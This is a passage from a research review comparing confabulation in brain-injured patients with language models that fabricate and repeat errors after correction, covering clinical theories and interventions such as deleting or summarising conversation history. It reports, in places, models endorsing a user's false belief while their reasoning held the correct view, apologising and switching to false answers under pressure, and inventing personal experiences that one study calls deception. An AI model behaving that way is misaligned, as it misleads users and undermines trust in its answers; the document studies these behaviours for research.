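Kan and colleagues (2010), in *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation*, tested general knowledge more directly. They asked people to judge misleading statements, such as one in which Moses took the animals onto the Ark. Many healthy people accept this statement even though they know it was Noah. Psychologists call this mistake a semantic illusion. Kim and colleagues use the same term for unrelated errors in language models.

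The researchers varied how closely the wrong name resembled the right one. Everyone accepted more false statements when the two were closely related. Both confabulating and non-confabulating patients had more trouble with related names than healthy people did. Only the confabulating patients also accepted unusually many statements with unrelated names.

Kan and colleagues explain this with two stages of checking. An unrelated name should seem wrong immediately, whereas telling Moses from Noah takes a more careful comparison. On this reading, confabulating patients have partly lost the quick sense that an answer is wrong.

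Their experiment shows that patients also fail to check general knowledge, but accepting a false statement is different from inventing one. In Nahum and colleagues' interviews, 18 of 19 patients gave at least one false answer about events in their lives or their current situation, but only 5 gave one about general knowledge.

Schnider's group has challenged strategic retrieval as an explanation for patients who act on false memories. Gilboa and colleagues found that confabulating patients failed both the two-run task and a test of telling very similar items apart, so the patients might have had a general problem with checking memories. Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanism of disorientation*, combined the two demands in one task and gave it to 21 patients with equally poor recall. Only failures of reality filtering were related to disorientation and separated the confabulating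 patients from the others.

This is good evidence that the two abilities differ. It is weaker evidence against strategic retrieval as a whole, because telling similar pictures apart does not test cue specification and tests only some of the ways people check a memory.

Dalla Barba and La Corte object to both theories on philosophical grounds. They argue that if the frontal lobes sort true memories from false ones, both theories require a small person inside the brain who already knows which is which. The extinction account offers a defense of reality filtering, because sea slugs and fruit flies can learn that a reward no longer follows, so the signal does not seem to need such a person.

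### Mistaking where a memory came from

People can remember something without knowing whether they did it, imagined it or heard about it. Marcia Johnson and colleagues call working this out source monitoring, and propose that confabulating patients do it badly. A patient may imagine going to work and later mistake the image for a memory of having gone. Evidence that he was in hospital conflicts with the memory but does not show him where the memory came from.

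Some evidence links such mistakes to a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe. Damage in and around this region can cause confabulation. In *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring*, a brain-scanning study, people who more often mistook imagined items for perceived ones had less activity there. The researchers suggest the region may help to mark imagined items as less real, perhaps as part of the feeling of rightness, but they describe its exact role as unclear.

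The main objection comes from Johnson's own work. Johnson and colleagues compared a confabulating patient with patients who had frontal damage but did not confabulate, and found that all of them were about equally poor at source monitoring. They concluded that this deficit may contribute to confabulation but cannot be the only cause.

Schnider suggests how the two theories might fit together. After a thought comes to mind, the brain stores it again, along with some record of whether it concerned reality. If the filter fails, the brain stores a thought about going to court as if it concerned reality. The next day, the patient may remember being in court, and source monitoring has no reliable record to use. This agrees with reports that patients sometimes remember living through events they have only talked about.

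### Habits mistaken for particular events

Gianfranco Dalla Barba's theory concerns temporal consciousness, his term for the experience of remembering one's own past, being oriented in the present and foreseeing one's own future. He distinguishes it from impersonal knowledge, such as knowing who used to be president. Many amnesic patients keep much of this knowledge, and can even name a medical breakthrough that is likely in the next ten years, but cannot remember what they did yesterday or imagine what they will do tomorrow.

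According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, temporal consciousness still works in confabulating patients but no longer has access to particular events, so it draws on habits and often-repeated events instead. A patient who can't remember yesterday may therefore wrongly report going to work or having dinner at home "as usual". The memory seems genuine because the patient has done these things many times before.

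Such confabulations can be hard to detect. While waiting for a brain scan, one patient, MG, told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who was being admitted. The radiologist believed him, but the friend did not exist. In one study, bizarre or implausible stories made up less than 5% of confabulations.

The best experimental evidence comes from a recognition test by Serra and colleagues, in which people studied some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients tended to treat the repeated items as ones they had seen only once, but non-confabulating amnesic patients did not. Dalla Barba's group has also reported confabulations about the past, present and future in 20 patients with different causes and locations of brain damage. A theory that concerns only memory of the past would explain this less easily.

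MG's case is harder to explain with this theory, because there is no evidence that he habitually took a friend to hospital. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no suitable habit is available, the brain may supply the most plausible explanation of the situation. This addition lets the theory cover more cases but makes it harder to test, because almost any plausible confabulation then counts as either a habit or a reasonable guess.

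Dalla Barba and La Corte's claim about anatomy is easier to test. They place temporal consciousness in the hippocampus, and hold that people can confabulate only if at least part of it still works. They cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had damage there. Schnider replies that even extensive damage to the hippocampus does not prevent confabulation. Dalla Barba and La Corte answer that one of his key cases, a patient with limbic encephalitis, had severe inflammation on the left side but only mild inflammation on the right. They accept that a confabulating patient whose hippocampus was completely destroyed on both sides would count against their theory.

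### Filling gaps and remembering what one would like

Dalla Barba and La Corte argue against the theory that patients confabulate to fill gaps in memory. If the theory were right, patients should confabulate wherever they have a gap, but they usually answer "I don't know" to questions in Dalla Barba's interview about things that nobody would remember.

Some patients do answer such questions. In 2009 Dalla Barba and Decaix described one and called the condition "confabulatory hypermnesia", meaning an excess of false memory. Kopelman's patients C and AB had also answered several of them. Gap-filling may therefore be important in a few patients without explaining most confabulation.

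The strongest evidence for it is the correlation Nahum and colleagues found between inventing answers about non-existent things and confabulating in the interview. Among the 15 patients who took both tests, it was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But the man with the spy stories had the highest score on both tests. Without him, the correlation in the published scores falls to about 0.30, which could easily be chance in a group of 14.

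Patients can fill gaps in their memory unintentionally. Early in the twentieth century, the psychiatrist Arnold Pick compared this to the way vision fills in the blind spot, the part of each eye that cannot detect light. A patient who fills gaps in this way would not notice that anything was missing, and so would have no reason to doubt the resulting memory.

Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues give motives a larger role. They propose that patients' wishes bias what they remember, so that confabulations portray an unpleasant present as better than it is. Supporting evidence includes their 2008 experiment, in which confabulations tended to be positive. In 2015, Alkathiri and colleagues also found a positive bias in what confabulating patients falsely recalled and recognised.

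However, a positive bias can arise without a wish. Patients in hospital have lost their health, their work and their independence, so if they mistake old habits for current events, the result will often be more pleasant than the truth, even if they have no preference for the pleasant version. Some confabulations are also distressing. One of Nahum's patients, for example, believed he had to arrange his wife and daughter's funeral.

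Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, tested whether pleasant material affects the filter. They gave 19 healthy adults the two-run task with neutral and pleasant photographs. People were slightly slower and less accurate with the pleasant ones, but the electrical sign of reality filtering was about the same for both.

The study did not include patients or unpleasant pictures, and pleasant photographs of landscapes or animals are a weak substitute for a patient's hope of going home. The researchers accept that motives may still affect what patients confabulate about and how readily they talk about it. For example, a wish to go home could make thoughts of home come to mind more often, and a failed filter would then let the patient act on them.

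### What the theories predict about correction

Suppose a nurse tells the lawyer, "You are a patient here, and you have no hearing today." Researchers developed these theories mainly to explain how confabulations arise, so the predictions in the table are inferences from the proposed mechanisms.

| Theory | Likely effect of the correction |
|---|---|
| Reality filtering | She may agree, but the next time she thinks of court, the hearing seems current again. |
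| Strategic retrieval | Contradiction alone does little if the memory feels right. Getting her to check it against something she knows may help. |
| Source monitoring | Explaining where the idea came from helps more than denying it. |
| Temporal consciousness | She gives up the hearing but may report another habit, such as a morning at the office. |
| Gap-filling | She may invent something else, unless she feels free to say "I don't know". |
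| Motivated confabulation | She resists bad news more than good news. |

If the brain stores thoughts again, as Schnider proposes, arguing with the nurse about the hearing may also lead the lawyer to remember the hearing later as something that happened. No experiment has established how often this happens.

In the treatment trial in Granada, Triviño and colleagues report that treated patients had little confidence in the few confabulations they still produced and were more aware of their memory problems. They argue that three weeks is too short to rebuild mental processes that an injury has destroyed. In their view, the patients could still check their memories but had not been doing so because nothing made them uncertain, an explanation that fits strategic retrieval best.

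A faulty reality filter remains possible, since patients might learn to distrust memories that still seem current. Giving patients the two-run task before and after treatment could test this. If they stopped acting on false memories but still made as many false positives in the second run, they would probably be compensating for the faulty filter by consciously checking their memories.

During treatment, patients also practiced naming the source of each item, so better source monitoring could explain part of the improvement. The gap-filling theory fits the results less well. If patients had mainly been filling gaps, they should have left more items unanswered after treatment, but they did not.

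### Which theories compete

Reality filtering and strategic retrieval differ most directly in how they explain patients who act on false memories. Studies by Schnider's group support the reality-filtering explanation, but the group also developed the theory, designed the tasks and ran most of the tests. Schnider acknowledges that the two-run task may predict reality confusion poorly when researchers select patients by a single cause of injury and do not match them for severity of amnesia.

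Reality filtering also conflicts with Dalla Barba's theory about the hippocampus, but the two theories describe what goes wrong in similar ways. For example, a patient who mistakes an old routine for today's obligation has both confused a habit with a particular event and failed to recognise that the memory is out of date. Schnider regards Dalla Barba's temporal account as compatible with reality filtering, but only for patients who confuse reality.

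The theories may all be partly right about false answers in conversation. Nahum and colleagues found that these answers were related to several measures, including the two-run task and the tendency to invent answers about things that do not exist. The best single predictor was the trail making test, in which people join numbers in order and then alternate between numbers and letters. The extra time patients needed for the second part, a measure of mental flexibility, accounted for 70% of the variation in false answers. That figure is probably too high, because the man with the spy stories gave the most false answers and was also extremely slow on the second part. Still, difficulty switching between ideas would fit theories in which patients fail to search further or reconsider their first answer.

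None of the measures predicted intrusions in the word list. In an earlier study, patients with more intrusions did relatively well on tests of memory and fluency, which suggests they were trying hard to recall more than they had retained. There is too little evidence to choose a theory of fantastic confabulation. The man with the spy stories failed both reality filtering tasks, but he also did badly on most other tests of memory and thinking.

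When reality filtering fails, something else may still determine whether a patient confabulates. Nahum and colleagues report rare patients with the confusion that the theory describes. These patients fail the filtering tasks, are disoriented and behave as if they were not in hospital, but they hardly speak and tell no false stories.

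## How far the comparison between patients and models holds

The retired psychiatrist who kept leaving therapy and the chatbot that vouched for Varghese both held to something false after a challenge. Learning about one from the other requires an argument in four steps:

1. Patients and models both produce specific falsehoods without intending to deceive.
2. In both, the falsehood persists because a check that should reject it fails.
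3. The check that fails in patients does the same job as the one that fails in models.
4. Findings about patients therefore suggest causes and remedies in models.

People who use the word "confabulation" for models don't always need the whole argument. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, mainly wanted a word that does not imply perception or consciousness. But they also hoped that a precise metaphor would guide the development of better models, which requires all four steps to hold. They compare a model to the left half of a brain whose right half is damaged, and suggest that a human reviewer can do what the right half would have done. Human review is sensible, but the anatomy adds little support for it, because Schnider links the confabulations that patients act on to the orbitofrontal cortex, not to the right hemisphere as a whole.

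### Intent and belief

Patients show they are sincere by acting against their own interests, as when people paralysed on one side tried to get up and go to work. With models, the lack of intent to deceive is usually an assumption. It is a reasonable one when a model invents a citation, but less so for the conversations in which the models in Tang and colleagues' study endorsed a false belief. Their written reasoning still contained the correct position, whereas a sincerely mistaken patient does not also have the correct position in mind.

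Whether a model believes its own fabrications is disputed. In *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners*, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024) told models to use the examples in an "Examples" section that the prompt did not contain. GPT-4 Turbo noted the missing section in 54% of its answers to one set of common-sense questions, but in fewer than 1% of its answers to arithmetic and reading questions. The researchers suggest that models "may honestly believe" the section exists, as a confabulating patient would, or may be making it up to please the user. The results fit both explanations, and also a more mundane one, that the models ignored an instruction they could not follow.

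By contrast, the psychiatric researchers De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that models have no memory of lived events, no conscious model of themselves and no executive control. On this view, a model has no beliefs to be sincere about. The argument from patients can survive this, since it requires only the absence of intent to deceive. But remedies that work by making a person doubt a belief are harder to transfer to models if models have no beliefs.

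### Whether a check fails

De Boer and colleagues also list the lack of built-in fact-checking as a feature of language models. If that description were complete, the comparison would not hold on this point, because patients have a check that fails, and models would never have had one.

But models do seem to have some ability to check their answers. Adding the word "Wait" makes them catch many more of their own errors, so Tsui concludes that they have the ability but need something to activate it.

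Models also produce signals that could trigger a check. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), nine models rated their confidence on 100 questions, once before reasoning and once after. Higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy. But none of the models consistently reasoned longer when their confidence was low. When they were confident, Anthropic's models often reasoned less, while several open models reasoned more.

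The models registered some uncertainty but did not use it. Triviño and colleagues suspected a different fault in their patients, who could still check their memories but felt no uncertainty that would make them do so.

In other cases, it is mainly the fact itself that is missing. Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for errors that survive every rewording, and justify the term by noting that confabulation in people can accompany an absence of relevant memories. That describes some patients, but many confabulations start from something true. Kopelman's patient C had been an aircraft technician, but that was 30 years earlier. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation: Bridge Between Neurology and Psychiatry* reports that in 1972 Berlyne described "momentary" confabulations as autobiographical and rooted in true memory. A misapplied true memory is closer to what Kim and colleagues call a semantic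 illusion.

Farquhar and colleagues' definition fits the clinical cases no better. It covers errors that change with the random seed, whereas the psychiatrist went looking for the same work at the same clinic. Both technical definitions are useful for sorting model errors, but neither identifies errors that behave like a patient's fixed false memory.

### Matching the theories

Whether the two checks do the same job depends on which clinical theory is right, because each theory describes a different check. The table pairs each theory with its nearest counterpart in a model. These pairings are inferences from the mechanisms, and the last two columns list results that would strengthen or weaken each pairing.

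| Clinical theory | Nearest mechanism in a model | Would support the match | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality filtering | A failed answer stays in the context and keeps its influence | The model goes back to failed answers whoever gave them | It drops failed answers quickly unless they are its own |
| Strategic retrieval: feeling of rightness | A high probability for the answer, or a strong "known entity" feature | Weakening the signal makes the model check or withdraw a false answer | The signal changes but the response to correction does not |
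| Strategic retrieval: later checking | The blind spot for errors in the model's own reply | Prompting a check repairs errors about facts the model can recall | The model checks and keeps those errors anyway |
| Source monitoring | A guess in the context looks like any other statement | Labelling it as a guess stops the model from building on it | The label makes no difference |
| Temporal consciousness | A common association replaces a particular fact | False answers are usually more familiar than the true ones | False answers are mostly arbitrary |
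| Gap-filling | The model guesses when its weights do not hold the fact | Permission to say "I don't know" removes most fabrications | Fabrications continue despite the permission |
| Motivated confabulation | Training that rewards agreeable answers | Changing the reward changes which falsehoods the model keeps | Models without that training keep the same ones |

Gap-filling is the best-supported explanation for confabulation in models, since they expressed uncertainty instead of making most of the errors that Kim and colleagues classed as confabulations once an instruction allowed it. But it is one of the weaker explanations for confabulation in patients, most of whom invented nothing when asked about people and places that do not exist. Models may therefore resemble a small minority of patients, such as Kopelman's AB, who answered questions that almost no one else did.

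The evidence on source monitoring is mixed. Gemma clearly used information about who had given an answer, but in *Contextual Drag*, labelling a draft as wrong did not remove its influence. Claude's confusion of George with Jerry in *Seinfeld* supports the temporal theory, but the changing names it gave George's girlfriend do not.

Models share several of these traits with healthy people as well as with patients. Kumaran and colleagues relate Gemma's tendency to keep its answer when that answer is visible to "choice-supportive bias", which psychologists study in ordinary human decisions. De Boer and colleagues point out that models can also be misled by the question about Moses and the Ark, but healthy people are too. When models share a trait with healthy people, the similarity gives no reason to look for the trait's cause in brain damage.

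### Failed extinction

If models had the same trouble with extinction that Schnider describes in patients, they should be slow to abandon any response that has stopped working, even in a simple game with no user to please.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) provides the closest test. People and models saw one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "zir", and chose left or right. A correct choice earned $25 or $5, and an incorrect one earned nothing. At some point, the correct choice for every word reversed without any announcement. Someone who worked this out could change their answer for "zir" too after a single failure with "baf".

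The researchers ran 41 sessions with people and 355 with models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They classed a session as showing inference if accuracy was significantly above chance on the trial after the first failure. In those sessions, people and models almost always got the first trial after the reversal wrong. On the next trial, people were right more than 90% of the time and models about 80%. These recovery rates are partly a result of selection, because the researchers chose the sessions by accuracy on that same trial. The frequency of such sessions is more informative. They were significantly less common in models than in people, and became more common as open models got larger.

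In the remaining sessions, the open models relearned gradually, but their difficulty still differed from the patients'. Nahum and colleagues' patients kept choosing the same face after that choice had failed, whereas Zeng and Wang required a model to apply one failure to a different word. A model can be poor at this kind of inference and still abandon a response that has failed.

Two other studies also count against a general extinction deficit. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), people and models had to discover a matching rule that later changed without notice. All the models except DeepSeek completed the first set in fewer rounds than people, and the fitted parameters suggested that models typically adapted more quickly than people to positive and negative feedback. DeepSeek was also more sensitive than people to negative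 feedback.

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compared people and language models on repeated choices between options that paid different amounts. After a rare result, people tended to switch options, sometimes even when the one they left had just paid well. None of the models did this, and they instead chose the option with the best recent outcome, which the researchers attribute to a strong recency bias. This is roughly the opposite of the problem in a patient who cannot learn that an old expectation no longer holds.

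These tasks use short answers and clear results, so they don't show what happens when a model has written a long false account. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied agents that write themselves a note after each failed attempt and read their notes before the next one. The agents used GPT-3.5 Turbo and performed tasks in a simulated household described in text.

In one task the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although every attempt began with the correct instructions. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed notes, at least half of the later notes were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 notes from those 16 tasks mentioned the right object.

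This looks much like the psychiatrist's daily search for her patients. The agent acted on a false account, got results that didn't match it, and wrote the same account again. But when Dixit and colleagues erased the notes before each attempt, the agent solved only two of the 16 tasks, both on the first try. It failed to solve the other 14 within ten attempts, even without false notes. The researchers also report inconsistent results for the original runs. They say the 16 tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve, but they count none of them as solved in their comparison of methods.

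A newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in all its notes and solved the same two tasks the agent had solved without notes. Mistaking the task may therefore have been a weakness of one older model.

The agent solved two tasks once its notes were gone, which suggests that text in the context caused its earlier failures, rather than a general inability to learn from failure. The same explanation would fit the solvers in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, which went back to options that the feedback had ruled out. A direct test would show a model a record of repeated failures and vary only whether they were its own or another model's. A fault in extinction should make the model repeat the failed answer in either case, whereas self-conditioning should make it do so mainly when the failures were its own. The second result seems likelier, because an answer attributed to another model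 had little effect on Gemma.

### The feeling of rightness

A model's counterpart to the feeling of rightness would have to vary with the answer, arise before any deliberate check, and help determine whether a check takes place. Fluent prose makes a fabrication sound certain, but it doesn't meet the first requirement, because a model writes an unlikely date as smoothly as a likely one.

The probability that a model assigns to its own words meets the first two requirements. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses this probability as a measure of confidence but describes it as a measure of fluency, which depends partly on things other than the quality of the answer. The third requirement is more doubtful, because the nine models did not reliably reason for longer when they stated low confidence.

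Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied a related signal, a model's judgement of whether it can answer a question at all. They asked "Can you answer this question correctly?" and calculated

*J* = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)].

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 20%, *J* is 0.75.

The researchers looked for where the judgement arises by scrambling the model's internal representation of the question's subject, then restoring one layer at a time to see which layers brought the judgement back. In Qwen2.5-7B, restoring layers about two thirds of the way through the model had the strongest effect. Earlier work had located stored facts about a third of the way through. The two studies did not trace the same thing under identical conditions, but training produced a similar pattern. Teaching the model facts mostly changed its early and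 middle layers, while training its judgement mostly changed the late ones.

Fu and colleagues then taught seven models new facts. All seven answered more questions correctly, but in six, *J* became worse at separating questions the model could answer from those it could not. The researchers measured this separation as the chance that a question the model gets right has a higher *J* than one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while this measure fell from 0.739 to 0.519. Larger Qwen models kept more of their ability to judge but tended to claim they could answer questions they could not.

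So a model's judgement of its own knowledge can be wrong, as can a patient's, according to theories of strategic retrieval. The match is only partial, because a feeling of knowing is about whether an answer is available, while a feeling of rightness is about an answer that has already come to mind. Fu and colleagues also state that their method does not test whether models work the way people do.

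Their last experiment is more relevant to repeated errors. Qwen2.5-7B wrote out solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers asked it at intervals whether it could solve the problem correctly. As the solution grew, *J* moved towards 1 when the model's final judgement was "yes" and towards 0 when it was "no". The model became more certain of its verdict, but this analysis did not measure whether the verdict was right. If the same happens in conversation, a model that has written a paragraph around a false date may be more confident in its answer than one that has written only the date.

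An objection seems to affect Gemma's confidence in its answer much more than it affects a patient's. Gemma gave an adviser's disagreement too much weight, whereas patients with a strong feeling of rightness would probably give it too little. But Kumaran and colleagues found that seeing its own answer kept Gemma from ever changing its mind when the advice was blank or agreed with that answer.

Conflicting evidence may have less effect when nobody points out the conflict. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that diagnosed cases with clear, missing or conflicting information. Its confidence dropped by about five points when information was missing, but conflicting information made no detectable difference. This resembles a patient who overlooks the hospital ward around him. However, the details of a case conflicted with each other,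 not with something the model had already said.

The decisive experiment would change the signal without changing the model's knowledge, and then correct the model. Ferrando and colleagues changed Gemma's "known entity" feature but did not then correct the model.

### Differences that affect correction

An amnesic patient may forget a nurse's correction within minutes, but a model still has the exact text of a correction until the conversation exceeds its context window. Amnesia therefore cannot explain why a model repeats a corrected error in a short chat. It is a closer comparison for a new chat, but still a loose one. In Baddeley and Wilson's experiments, a wrong guess kept influencing patients after they had forgotten the correction, whereas a model in a new chat no longer has the text of either the wrong answer or the correction.

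Patients who confabulate tend to defend what they have said, whereas models often apologise and change their answers, even when the correction is false. Theories of why false memories resist evidence can therefore help explain errors that a model repeats after correction, but they explain little about a model that replaces one fabrication with another, except where gap-filling applies.

Patients and models also make errors about different subjects. Nahum and colleagues' patients were mostly wrong about their own lives or situation, while most of the model errors that researchers study concern general knowledge, such as dates, citations and trivia. A patient who is wrong about last night has lost access to an event he lived through, but there is no such event behind a court case that a model invents.

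Models do sometimes invent a personal past. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) describes a reasoning model that made up experiences, such as volunteering on a crisis line, in about 40% of its turns when a user shared something personal and invited a similar reply. The rate was close to zero when the material did not invite this. An instruction could remove the behaviour, but would be unlikely to change the mind of a patient who is convinced he must be in court. The study calls these inventions deception, so even its closest parallel to autobiographical confabulation does not clearly meet the criterion of "no intent to deceive".

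Finally, a model has no lesion. A patient's memory worked before the injury, so doctors have a baseline for comparison, and in many cases the memory recovers. A model that rarely corrects itself has not lost an ability. Tsui attributes the behavior to training examples that contained few corrections, which is closer to a gap in education than to an injury. Cavus and colleagues deliberately damaged a model by switching off nine neurons, but that shows what those neurons contribute, not how ordinary fabrication begins.

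### Attempts to apply the clinical work

A few projects have used clinical ideas to study fabrication more directly. *The Character of Confabulation*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, turned Kopelman's distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation into three measurements:

- the entropy of the model's word choices, as a sign of confident delivery
- how much the model elaborated on its answer
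- the gap between the confidence it reported and its actual confidence, as a sign of failed self-monitoring

The study classified 200 answers to trivia questions from one small model with 1.5 billion parameters. With reasoning on, the model attempted every question and confabulated 66% of the time. The study counted 29% of the answers as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked. With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of the questions. Accuracy was 17% with reasoning and 3% without.

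The contrast between refusing and inventing is useful because an accuracy score alone doesn't show it. The clinical labels are less convincing. Kopelman's spontaneous confabulations occur without prompting, but every answer in this study was a reply to a question, so all of them would count as provoked in the original sense. The study uses "spontaneous" for answers that are confident and elaborate. Its categories agreed well with 50 hand-labelled examples (κ = 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which shows that the labels are consistent but not that they correspond to anything in patients. Low entropy is also a questionable sign of confidence in a whole claim, since Chakrabarti found that entropy falls quickly even while a model is generating an unsupported claim.

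*Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation* (Šardi and Repovš, 2025) proposes giving people and models parallel tasks. The tasks adapt a standard experiment in which people study a list of related words and then falsely remember a related word that was not on it. The new version would draw on long-term memory and use ambiguous or misleading cues, so that a correct answer requires some checking. Šardi and Repovš expect models to confabulate more when a prompt is vague. The design is well suited to testing whether checking serves the same function in people and models, but it is still a plan without results, and it does not mention testing patients.

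In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) collected 212 false answers from a human non-expert who answered questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming from memory. Marín paired each answer with a correct one of similar length and tested how often software rated the correct answer as closer in meaning to the question. It did so for 69% to 78% of the pairs, depending on the software. The range was 73% to 76% for false answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote on request, and 88% to 97% for a popular set of machine-written hallucinations.

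The dataset gives good reason to suspect that detectors do worse on realistic errors than on standard tests. It is weaker evidence about confabulation. The human writer guessed at questions they knew they couldn't answer, which is not a false memory, and Claude produced falsehoods because the researcher asked for them. The human and model errors are about equally hard to detect, but that does not show that they have a common cause. Marín also acknowledges that all the human answers came from one person.

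None of these three projects tested correction. Kumaran and colleagues gave one round of advice. *Honest Lying* comes closest to repeated correction among work that draws on the clinical literature. Its agent received the instructions again before every attempt, but nobody told it that its notes were wrong.

### The claim that the likeness is formal

Borrill (2026), in *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, makes the strongest claim for the comparison, that the parallel between fabrication in models and confabulation in Korsakoff syndrome is formal and not a metaphor. Borrill defines a pattern of failure with four conditions:

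1. The system commits to each step in order and cannot revise it later.
2. Nothing reports back on whether the result makes sense.
3. A signal that the process has finished passes for a sign that it succeeded.
4. The system cannot detect the resulting error by itself.

The misleading signal is the conviction that a memory is real in a patient, and fluent text in a model. Borrill finds the same pattern in email, file synchronisation and a method of transferring data between computers.

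Showing that two things have the same form requires listing the parts of each, matching them up and showing that the matched parts are related in the same way. Borrill offers a definition and tables of parallels but does not do this. The definition is also too broad to explain why people with Korsakoff syndrome confabulate so much more than other people, because Borrill applies it to healthy human memory and email as well.

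Borrill's own five-row comparison undermines the claim because it gives patients and models different root causes. It attributes the patients' confabulation to hippocampal damage that stops memories from being committed, and the models' to an architecture that lacks reflection. The comparison also treats Korsakoff confabulation as gap-filling, which explains only some patients. Dalla Barba and La Corte hold that people cannot confabulate unless part of the hippocampus still works.

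Models don't fully meet the fourth condition either. GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about them separately. A model cannot erase a word it has written, but it can retract the word in the next sentence, and reasoning models often do. Borrill reports no experiment. Borrill discusses how false output arises and why someone outside has to detect it, but does not predict what a patient or a model will do once that person points out the error.

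### Borrowing remedies

De Boer and colleagues liken only the observable behaviour and call the underlying mechanisms "fundamentally different". Their table of parallels lists repetitiveness as a feature of hallucinations but not of confabulations in either people or machines, so the comparison was not designed for falsehoods that persist after correction.

De Boer and colleagues nevertheless suggest remedies. In cognitive behavioural therapy, people who hallucinate learn to ask whether an experience makes sense and whether others share it. The researchers compare this to having a model reason step by step, estimate its uncertainty, consult sources or submit its answer to other models. These may be good ideas, but each was already an established technique in machine learning. If the mechanisms in people and models differ as much as the researchers say, a therapy's success in people is weak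 evidence that its counterpart will work in a model.

The comparison would be more useful if it led to a prediction that research on models does not already suggest. The Granada trial may provide one, because its patients seem to have learned to answer more carefully, not just to recall particular facts. If models respond similarly, correcting a model on several unrelated questions early in a conversation should make it fabricate less on later ones. Self-conditioning should instead make it fabricate more, because the context would contain more of its own mistakes.

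## Which interventions change the causes of repeated fabrication

Starting a new conversation removes a fabrication from the context but does not change the weights that may have produced it, so whether a restart helps depends on what caused the error. Restarting worked for every model in one recent experiment but repaired almost nothing in another.

### Removing the error from the context

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, used scripted conversations in which a user insists, more and more strongly, on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then backs down. To measure how much of the pressure remained, Shnaidman calculated

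Δ = p_after(*w*) − p_clean(*w*),

where *w* is the user's wrong answer, p_after is the probability the model gives it once the user has backed down, and p_clean is its probability in a conversation with no pressure. On one set of questions, a small Qwen model gave the wrong answer a probability of 9% without pressure and 93% under pressure. When the user then asked the model to ignore the pressure, the probability fell only to 73%, so Δ was about 0.63.

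Shnaidman tested seven open models on two sets of questions, giving 14 combinations. The table shows in how many of these the model returned almost completely to its normal behaviour after each remedy.

| Remedy | Combinations restored, of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the pressure | 2 |
| The user admits that the claim was wrong | 2 |
| A system instruction warns about the earlier messages | 2 |
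| The model has to verify its answer | 3 |
| Software replaces the conversation with a neutral summary | 11 |
| Software replaces it with a reconstruction of the factual task | 12 |
| Software deletes the messages containing the pressure | 14 |

The bottom row's result is nearly true by definition, because deleting the pressure leaves almost the same text as the comparison conversation. The top four rows are more informative because they show that a retraction does not cancel the effect of the text above it. Deleting some of the pressure helped only partly. In five combinations where the effect was strong, the average Δ was 0.46 with the full history, 0.28 without the more forceful messages, and zero only when all the pressure was deleted.

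Starting a new chat did far less for the persistent errors that Tran studied. It fixed none of the original 81, and at most about 2% in larger runs with two other models. The main difference is that Shnaidman's scripted user had put the wrong answer into the conversation, whereas Tran's models had produced theirs from their weights, which a new chat doesn't change.

A restart can also help a user diagnose an error. If a new chat gives the right answer, the old context was probably part of the problem. Deleting text is unlikely to be enough if the same false answer returns. This test is rough, because random token choice can also change the answer. Shnaidman's conversations included the models' own replies, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the user's insistence from the models' tendency to stay consistent with their earlier replies.

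Software can also remove just the model's replies and keep the user's messages. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked at 729 GPT-5.2 replies in 150 real conversations. An automatic classifier judged that 14% of the replies wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply, and in 27 cases it was a false fact. The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated Wikipedia text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The classifier found none of the 27 false facts in the new answers.

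This result does not show a complete cure, or that the new answers were true, because the classifier checked for facts carried over from earlier replies and the new history had none to carry over. GPT-5.2 also treated the filler as its own work, and in one reply it apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

Removing the model's replies causes problems when the user refers back to them. In one of the real conversations, a user asked for citations and then wrote, "The second one is not working." Without the earlier reply, the model cannot identify the reference. Huang and colleagues found that replacing all the model's replies with a placeholder lowered quality modestly, while replacing them with one-sentence summaries often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better. Deleting the whole history lowered quality much more, even though about 36% of the users'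 later messages made sense on their own.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback on tasks with answers that could be scored. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, received each task's requirements a few at a time. Software then replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks scored as right or wrong, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

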